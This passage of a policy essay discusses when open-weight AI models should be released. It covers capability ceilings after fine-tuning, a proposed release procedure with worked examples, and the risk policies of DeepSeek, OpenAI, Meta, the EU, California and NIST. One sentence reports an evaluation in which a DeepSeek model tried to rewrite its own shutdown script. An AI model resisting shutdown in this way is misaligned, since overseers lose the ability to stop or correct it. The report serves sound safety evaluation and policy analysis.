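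That supply could shrink, because in October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not API access. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (CNAS, 2026), an essay from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, describes the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open weights. It also cites a Reuters report that officials had discussed barring the public release of the most advanced models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) predicts that a cut-off would do the most damage to start-ups and research institutions that chose Chinese models as an alternative to American ones.

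An export ban does this damage only if it makes the weights unavailable to new users. A developer that holds back one model takes away much less, because people can keep using the previous ones. The argument for independence is therefore strong against a general ban but fairly weak against withholding Cedar for a few months, unless Cedar would be the only good open model a government is willing to use.

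Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, worries about that situation. He argues that if American developers withdraw, the world will use Chinese models that may be more dangerous. He wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet standards for performance and safety, and to favour such models in its own purchasing. He also wants leading closed developers to sell American open-weight companies the right to train on their models' outputs. This last proposal would raise what the open models can do after further training, as well as their scores at release. The safety standard would have to apply to what a model can do after further training, or the government could pay for models that pass only until somebody retrains them.

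### Whether open weights are the urgent problem

Some people who fear advanced AI think this debate is a distraction. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that the greatest danger is AI that improves itself, and that this will happen first inside the leading closed laboratories, because current open models aren't capable enough and their users lack the computing power. The post proposes stopping development at the frontier, which doesn't require banning open weights. Its author discloses working for a company that serves open models.

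*Open Questions On Open Weights* adds that closed models have stayed about six months ahead, so they could provide early warning of dangers in open models if developers can keep the closed ones under control. AISI and Barry estimate a similar lead for hacking. The blog post's main concern is that safety advocates who fight a large industry coalition over open weights would use up political influence they need for the risk of a takeover, where waiting for a first disaster could be fatal.

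These arguments are about how campaigners should use limited time and goodwill. They don't give a developer with Cedar's test results a reason to publish the model. Running the tests and acting on them costs the developer money and causes some delay, but doesn't use up anyone's political influence. The arguments are more relevant to a regulator, who might reasonably supervise frontier training before writing detailed rules for open releases.

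### A combined procedure

The following procedure combines the three rules. The ceiling has an absolute cap, the comparison with existing models applies only below that cap, and the gap determines how much more testing a model needs. Apparently no developer has adopted this procedure. The closest published proposal, the tiered system by Özcan and colleagues, doesn't use the gap.

1. *Fix the numbers.* Before testing, the developer writes down the threshold, a margin for chance, the allowance, the training budget, and f, the share of the possible improvement that it expects the evaluator to find.
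2. *Train both models.* An outside evaluator trains the new model and the best open comparator with the same budget.
3. *Apply the cap.* If the ceiling plus the margin reaches the threshold, the developer withholds the weights, whatever other models can do.
4. *Compare.* If the model is below the cap but exceeds the comparator by more than the allowance, the developer offers it only as a hosted service. It can publish the weights when the comparator catches up, or when an outside body finds that the expected benefits exceed the expected harm.
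5. *Use the gap.* For the skill that training could still add, the evaluator adds a second margin of (C − R) × (1 − f) / f, where R is the score without refusals. If the total now reaches the threshold, the developer stages the release while the evaluator continues training.
6. *Publish and record.* A model that passes every step becomes an open download. The record shows how far each number would have to move to change the decision.

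With a margin of 5 for chance and f at 0.7, the three models come out as follows.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling plus margin for chance | 49 | 57 | 65 |
| With the second margin added | 61.4 | 57.9 | 66.7 |
| Decision with a comparator of 45 | Staged | Hosted service only | Withheld |
| Decision with a comparator of 58 | Staged | Open download | Withheld |

With two margins, the guess about f can delay Alder's release but can't block it. Suppose the evaluator keeps training Alder until it expects to have found 85% of the possible improvement. If the ceiling has risen only to 47, the total is 57.6 and the evaluation moves on to the remaining stages. If the ceiling has risen to 50, the total is still above 61 and testing continues. If the ceiling has risen to 55, Alder has reached the cap and the developer withholds it.

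The cap also limits the drift that rule two alone would allow. With these numbers, developers who follow the procedure can't raise the comparator past 55.

Each opposing argument is about the value of a particular number. Someone who agrees with Lambert can set a higher threshold for hacking than for biology. Someone who puts national independence first can argue in step 4 that H is large. They should do so before the tests, because someone who has already seen a score of 60 can very easily find reasons why the threshold should have been 70.

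### A case the procedure handles badly

Suppose a careless rival publishes a model with a trained ceiling of 70, and thousands of people download it. Cedar, with a ceiling of 60, is now weaker than a model any attacker can get. The procedure still rules out releasing Cedar, because the cap in step 3 doesn't depend on what other models can do. Withholding Cedar barely hinders attackers, but a government that won't run the rival's model, or a hospital that needs to examine an attack on its own computers, has to use an older model.

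One fix is to let a model exceed the cap if its ceiling is no higher than the comparator's, with an allowance of zero, even at the upper end of the error range. Cedar would then qualify because it trails by 10 points, and its release wouldn't raise the best open score. But once one developer broke the cap, every other developer could publish up to the new level. Cedar might also be cheaper to run than the rival's model, or better at one part of an attack.

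An outside body could reasonably grant the exception for hacking, particularly if defenders were asking for the weights. The exception is harder to justify for a pandemic weapon. A second model that runs on ordinary computers could give the ability to people who would never have managed to use the first, and one of them might be enough to start a pandemic.

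## What developers' policies and public rules require

A developer deciding whether to release a model is subject to its own written policy, if it has one, and to the laws of the places where it does business. None of these currently requires the combined procedure. They differ on four points that determine how much assurance a pass provides: whether the evaluator tests the model as shipped or after further training, what the results are compared against, what the developer must do if the model fails, and who outside the company can check the evaluation.

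Company policies are voluntary, and a company can rewrite its own before a difficult release. California law now penalises large developers that break their published policies, while the EU's AI Act imposes duties directly.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek took the 12-page summary of its December 2026 risk policy off its website within a day, so outsiders rely on press reports and on copies that readers saved. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that a model needs separate approvals for the hosted service and for download.

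DeepSeek grades each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A model with an ordinary average score can therefore be in the top tier for one of these risks.

| Tier | Where the model stands | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The normal safety evaluation |
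| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, mitigations, tests without the hosted service's filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

Kimi K3 would have been an L2 model for cyberattacks in July 2026, since it beat GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench but was far behind the leading US models.

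The safety margin is the distance between a red line and the risk that remains after mitigation. DeepSeek takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory. 观察者网 reports that the five red lines describe unacceptable outcomes by the setting the model runs in, who might cause harm, and what the model can do. DeepSeek must record the margin internally, but the press accounts give no minimum size for it. ChinaTechNews reports that the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers and doesn't promise to publish its margin analyses.

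DeepSeek's margin is the gap between the measured score and the threshold, whereas the margin m in rule one is a number the evaluator adds to the measured score before comparing it with the threshold. If a model has a ceiling of 52 and the threshold is 60, DeepSeek's margin is 8 points, and somebody at the company decides whether that is enough. Under rule one, the same model passes if m is 5 and fails if m is 12, and anyone who knows the numbers can see why.

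It is also unclear whether DeepSeek would measure a score of 52. As described, its tests for open release score the model as shipped, with the hosted service's filters switched off but the refusal training still in the weights. None of the accounts mentions removing that training or training the model further.

Comparing models by their shipped scores can put a model in the wrong tier. Suppose the strongest open model scores 35 as shipped and 45 after further training, while a new model scores 30 as shipped and 52 after equal training. The new model is 5 points behind as shipped, so it counts as L1 and gets no red-line analysis. But it leads by 7 points after training and belongs in at least L2.

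The policy also considers a model's inclinations. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) explains that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people but isn't inclined to from one that is inclined to. This makes sense for a hosted model, but anyone who downloads a model can change its inclinations with a small amount of fine-tuning, so inclinations should count for very little in deciding whether to release the weights.

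Even without fine-tuning, a model can behave very differently depending on whether the provider's filters are in place. In an evaluation that DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI, DeepSeek's V4-Pro-0813 tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them.

Both comparators change over time. If a careless rival publishes a stronger model, a DeepSeek model that was L2 last week becomes L1, and DeepSeek can release it after a normal evaluation. The L3 boundary rises whenever closed models improve. The policy partly addresses this drift by requiring, according to the technology outlet 智东西, that DeepSeek's risk estimates record a release's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal contribution. The outlet mentions no limit on the cumulative figure, but recording it would at least let the committee see the total rising.

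If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it does not go ahead with the release. An L3 model without a sufficient margin can still run as a hosted service if it gets separate approval.

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts, but the accounts describe no requirement to do so. ChinaTechNews adds that the teams that evaluate a model must be independent of those that release it. Each model card includes a public statement that lists the risks evaluated, summarises the results and gives the reasons for the release. Readers could use it to check that DeepSeek ran the tests, but probably not to tell how close the model came to a red line.

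### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High threshold if it can automate either whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches the Critical threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

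Unlike DeepSeek's policy as reported, OpenAI's framework calls for further training when a model's weights are to be released. Under it, evaluators are supposed to estimate what an attacker with the expected level of access could get out of the model, and fine-tuning is the example given for a weights release. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss followed from this requirement. However, the framework sets no training budget, so two evaluators could both comply and report different maximum capabilities.

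OpenAI's High threshold for biology counts only the help a model gives novices beyond what they could get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. That baseline is fixed, so it excludes all later models, however many people have downloaded them. For self-improvement, OpenAI compares its researchers' output with their 2024 baseline.

A separate clause lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires in response to a rival's release, but the capability threshold stays the same. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if it has rigorously confirmed that the rival's system exists without comparable safeguards, and only if doing so wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than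 the rival's.

For open weights, some of these conditions are easy to meet. Anyone can confirm that a rival's model is available to download. If that model has no refusal training, almost any refusal training makes OpenAI's model "more protective" on release day, although a downloader can remove it cheaply. The condition about overall risk is the main constraint. Under a strict reading, it is rule two with an allowance close to zero, and OpenAI would have to train both models further to show that it had met the condition.

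OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before the company deploys a High model externally. Account bans and monitoring don't work on downloaded weights, so OpenAI can't openly release a model that can reach High with further training unless the model has a safeguard that withstands fine-tuning or OpenAI invokes the framework's clause on rivals. For a Critical model, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

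OpenAI may soon replace this framework. Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, OpenAI's announcement that it had classed Astra as Critical still linked to the April 2025 version, and the company appears not to have published a replacement since.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document from May 2026, explains how the company meets Californian and European law. It treats the results of a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what people may later get from a model, so it adds a safety margin. OpenAI says that in practice it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. This is stricter than waiting for proof of danger, but the framework doesn't specify the size of the margin.

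OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The governance framework sets a threshold roughly a hundred times lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. However, its top two tiers for biology and hacking largely repeat the Preparedness Framework's descriptions of High and Critical, so the level of capability at which OpenAI expects a disaster is about the same.

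OpenAI also commits to documenting why it considers a model's risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. For an open-weight model, the obvious condition is a cheaper or better way of training it further. Recording the break-even budget from rule one would show how close that condition is to being met.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The governance framework mentions performance levels that OpenAI sets before testing, but doesn't state them. Outsiders face the same obstacle METR faced with gpt-oss.

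### Meta and other publishers of weights

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares the policies of large developers with the EU's code. For Meta, it lists version 1.1 of the Frontier AI Framework, from July 2025. Meta built the framework around specific catastrophes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, and assesses how much a model would help someone cause one.

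Meta rates a model's risk as critical if the model would uniquely enable one of these scenarios, and it then stops development. The risk is high if the model would help significantly but not be enough by itself. Meta keeps a high-risk model inside the company until mitigations reduce the risk to moderate, the level at which it can release a model.

Under Meta's policy, a new model doesn't "uniquely" enable a scenario if an attacker could carry it out with other tools. Meta sets no date for those tools, so the baseline can rise with each competitor's release. OpenAI's baseline for biology is fixed at 2021.

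Meta's evaluators prepare a test version of the model that reflects the tools and supporting software an attacker might add, and judge it under the planned form of release. But Meta's framework sets no fine-tuning budget, and an evaluator who added good hacking tools without changing the weights could reasonably claim to have followed it. Meta's own staff decide whether to rate the result high or moderate.

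METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve developers, including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Cohere. Most of the twelve have published the weights of at least one model. The policies share three main components, which are capability thresholds, security against theft of the weights, and deployment safeguards. Once a developer publishes the weights, securing them has no purpose and most deployment safeguards stop working. The capability thresholds still apply, but they offer no protection if evaluators compare them with the model's score at release instead of its score after further training.

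The Future of Life Institute's comparison from November 2025 includes DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud but lists no policy for any of them. A year later, DeepSeek had written its tiers, and Z.ai had co-written its framework with Concordia AI. Z.ai's framework is the only one of these documents whose central test is what the model can do after further training. Alibaba and Tencent have recently announced that they will reduce the ability of their advanced models to carry out cyberattacks, according to 观察者网. Such announcements don't establish how capable the models could become after further training, and hacking is the ability that developers have found hardest to separate from ordinary programming.

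### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act binds anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, test it against attacks, and assess and reduce the risks. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

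The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French developer Mistral signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's requirements in another way.

The code comes closer than any company policy to requiring developers to measure the most a model can do after further training. Evaluators must use methods that minimise the risk of underestimating a model, and the code gives fine-tuning as an example. They must also be at least as good at eliciting the model's capabilities as the relevant attackers. Attackers can retrain an open-weight model, so an evaluator who tests only the shipped version does not meet this standard. However, the code lets the developer choose which attackers are relevant. Using Zhang's attacker profiles, which are fixed before testing, would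 close this gap.

Signatories must also set measurable thresholds for acceptable risk and explain how these guide their decisions. The thresholds need a margin for abilities the tests missed and for later improvements. If the risk isn't acceptable, the signatory must not put the model on the market until it has reduced the risk. The safeguards it relies on must withstand attacks, including fine-tuning.

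METR (2025) turned the code's safety chapter into a template that companies can fill in, with a separate heading for "similarly safe or safer models". This is the code's version of a marginal-risk test. A developer can go through a lighter process, without outside evaluators, if its new model is no more dangerous than a reference model. The conditions are much stricter than those of rule two:

- The reference model has been through a full risk assessment or was on the market before the code, and the developer has good insight into how it works and which safeguards it has.
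- The new model scores no higher on any relevant benchmark, apart from negligible error.
- No known difference between the two models, such as in their safeguards or in what people can do with them, would be likely to raise the risk.

A newly published model from a careless rival can't serve as the baseline, because nobody has assessed it fully. This prevents the worst form of drift, in which the least responsible developer sets the baseline. The allowed increase over the baseline is effectively zero, so a series of small increases can't raise it either.

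The last condition should also stop a developer from using a hosted model to justify releasing an open one, because two models with the same score are not equally safe if anyone can retrain one of them. The benchmark condition is the weak point because the code accepts quick tests, and two models that score the same as shipped can differ widely after further training. A developer that wants to rely on this route for open weights should train both models before comparing them, although the code does not plainly require it.

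Elsewhere, the code exempts a developer from protecting a model's weights against theft if the model is less capable than one that people can already download. This follows the same logic as rule two, which is sound here because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available for free.

As a guide, the Commission treats someone who modifies a model as its new provider if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing power of the original run. For gpt-oss-120b, a third is about 700,000 hours on H100 processors, or $1.4 million to $2.8 million at the prices in Mowshowitz's estimate. If a professional team spent $100,000 teaching the model to hack, its training would fall far below that threshold. Under European law, no new provider would then be responsible for the altered model, which is a good reason to make the original developer test what the model can do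 after such training.

Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model and normally have to bring in independent evaluators. The AI Office can ask for access to a model and test it. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but if the weights are open, the order can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

### California and the US federal government

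California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how much outsiders were involved. OpenAI's framework under this law is its governance framework.

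SB 53 sets no capability threshold and does not require developers to fine-tune a model before release. It requires a developer to follow its own framework. If the framework commits the company to further train and test a model before releasing its weights, skipping that step can bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Testing only the shipped model is not a violation if the framework doesn't mention further training. A developer can therefore reduce its legal exposure by committing to less, and a regulator who wants developers to test what models can do after further training would have to add that requirement to the law.

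The law's definition of catastrophic risk sets an unusually strict baseline. It excludes risks from information that people can already get in much the same form from a public source, but only if that source isn't itself an AI foundation model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's open-weight model, as the existing source. For dangers that consist of information, such as instructions for making a pathogen, this stops developers from using each released model to justify the next. The exclusion is less relevant to AI agents, whose danger lies in carrying out the attack.

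The state's attorney general enforces the law, and employees who report serious dangers have legal protection. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office. Apart from what whistleblowers reveal, outsiders see only what a developer chooses to put in its summary, and the law lets it remove trade secrets.

The US federal government has issued guidance on open-weight models but has set no test for releasing them. In July 2024, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended against restricting open weights at that time. It advised the government to collect evidence on their marginal risk and be ready to act if the evidence changed. The agency had in mind models that were far better at answering questions than at carrying out tasks.

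The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a second draft of its voluntary guidelines on misuse of powerful models in January 2025. NIST recommends assessing marginal risk and asks developers to plan for being unable to take back published weights. The draft lists sensible practices but doesn't set a threshold a model must meet before release.

CAISI, part of NIST, does more in practice by testing open models, but its tests set no condition on release. It did no further training when it tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so the results give other developers only the scores of those models as released to compare against.

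### Safe harbours, export controls and free speech

A developer may find that further training makes its model dangerous. If it publishes the weights anyway and somebody uses them in an attack, the victims' lawyers can use that finding to show that it foresaw the danger. A developer that never tested the model this way can say that it didn't know. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to avoid the test, even though the developer needs the result to decide whether to release the weights.

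A safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it takes certain steps in advance, could reverse that incentive. The Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, has proposed one for open weights. The effect of a safe harbour depends on which steps count. If a test of the shipped model were enough, a developer whose model had a score of 15 and a ceiling of 62 would gain protection for a release that rule one forbids. A useful version would require an outside evaluator to train the model within a stated budget, and would protect only developers whose models passed. It should also lapse if the developer withheld results.

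Export controls are poorly suited to open weights. An export licence depends on where something is going and who will receive it, but anyone in any country can download published weights. A government can therefore control their export only by controlling their publication. US export rules have traditionally not covered published technology, and the short-lived 2025 rule on model weights also exempted published weights.

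China's draft controls of October 2026 would reach further, since they cover the overseas deployment of models that contain listed technologies. Whether a model needs a licence would depend on the technologies it contains, not on how dangerous it becomes after further training, so a harmless model could need one and a dangerous model might not. A licence also wouldn't replace a safety test, because it governs who gets the technology abroad, and people inside China could still misuse the model.

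Chinese officials have other ways to influence releases. In September 2025, the country's most influential AI standards body issued the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The framework responds to the worldwide spread of open-source models, adds the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and includes a scheme for grading risks. It is guidance, but Chinese developers have reason to pay attention to it because officials are also discussing whether to bar the most advanced models from public release. A developer with a written test like the one DeepSeek published can propose it as an alternative to a general ban.

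In the United States, a law that required a licence to publish weights would face a First Amendment objection. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeals judges treated encryption source code as speech and struck down a licensing scheme for publishing it. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code.

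The case for protecting weights as speech is weaker than the case for protecting source code, because programmers read code to learn how something works and nobody can read 753 billion numbers that way. Researchers do, however, study weights with software and publish what they find. The precedent most helpful to a regulator is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which an appeals court accepted that code for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it. The order targeted what the code did, and the judges thought it restricted no more speech than necessary.

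On that reasoning, a release test would be more likely to be upheld than a general licence. The test would block publication only when a model passed a written threshold for a dangerous ability, so it would be aimed at what the weights do. A licence that let officials refuse permission for any powerful model would look much more like censorship. Using a trained ceiling adds a difficulty, because the government would be blocking a model's publication over what strangers might turn it into. It would need to show that the assumed attacker and budget were realistic, and the natural evidence would be the budget, methods and break-even figure in the developer's record.

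### The documents compared

| Document | Which model the evaluator tests | Comparator | After a fail | Who can check | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's policy | The weights without hosted filters; no further training reported | The strongest open model and leading closed models | No download; hosting needs separate approval | An internal committee; the public sees a summary | Voluntary, and removed from the website |
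| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A fine-tuned version if OpenAI will publish the weights | For biology, the tools of 2021; a rival's release can lower the required safeguards | No deployment without sufficient safeguards; at Critical, a halt to development | Internal advisers and a board committee | Voluntary |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | The model under test, with the result taken as a lower bound | For biology, the tools of 2021 | No deployment until mitigations suffice | California's attorney general and the EU's AI Office | OpenAI chooses the content; California can penalise breaches |
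| Meta's Frontier AI Framework, version 1.1 | A version with the tools an attacker might add; no set fine-tuning budget | Other means of causing the same catastrophe | No release at high; a halt to development at critical | Meta's own staff | Voluntary |
| EU code of practice | A version tested with methods that match the likely attackers', which can include fine-tuning | For the lighter process, a model that meets the code's conditions for a safe reference | No release until the risk is acceptable | The AI Office and, normally, independent evaluators | A voluntary code under a binding Act |
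| California's SB 53 | The version named in the developer's own framework | Public sources other than AI models, for risks from information | The steps in the developer's own framework | The attorney general, with help from whistleblowers | Binding on large developers |
| NIST's draft guidelines | Left to the developer | What people can do without the model | No set consequence | No enforcing body | Voluntary |
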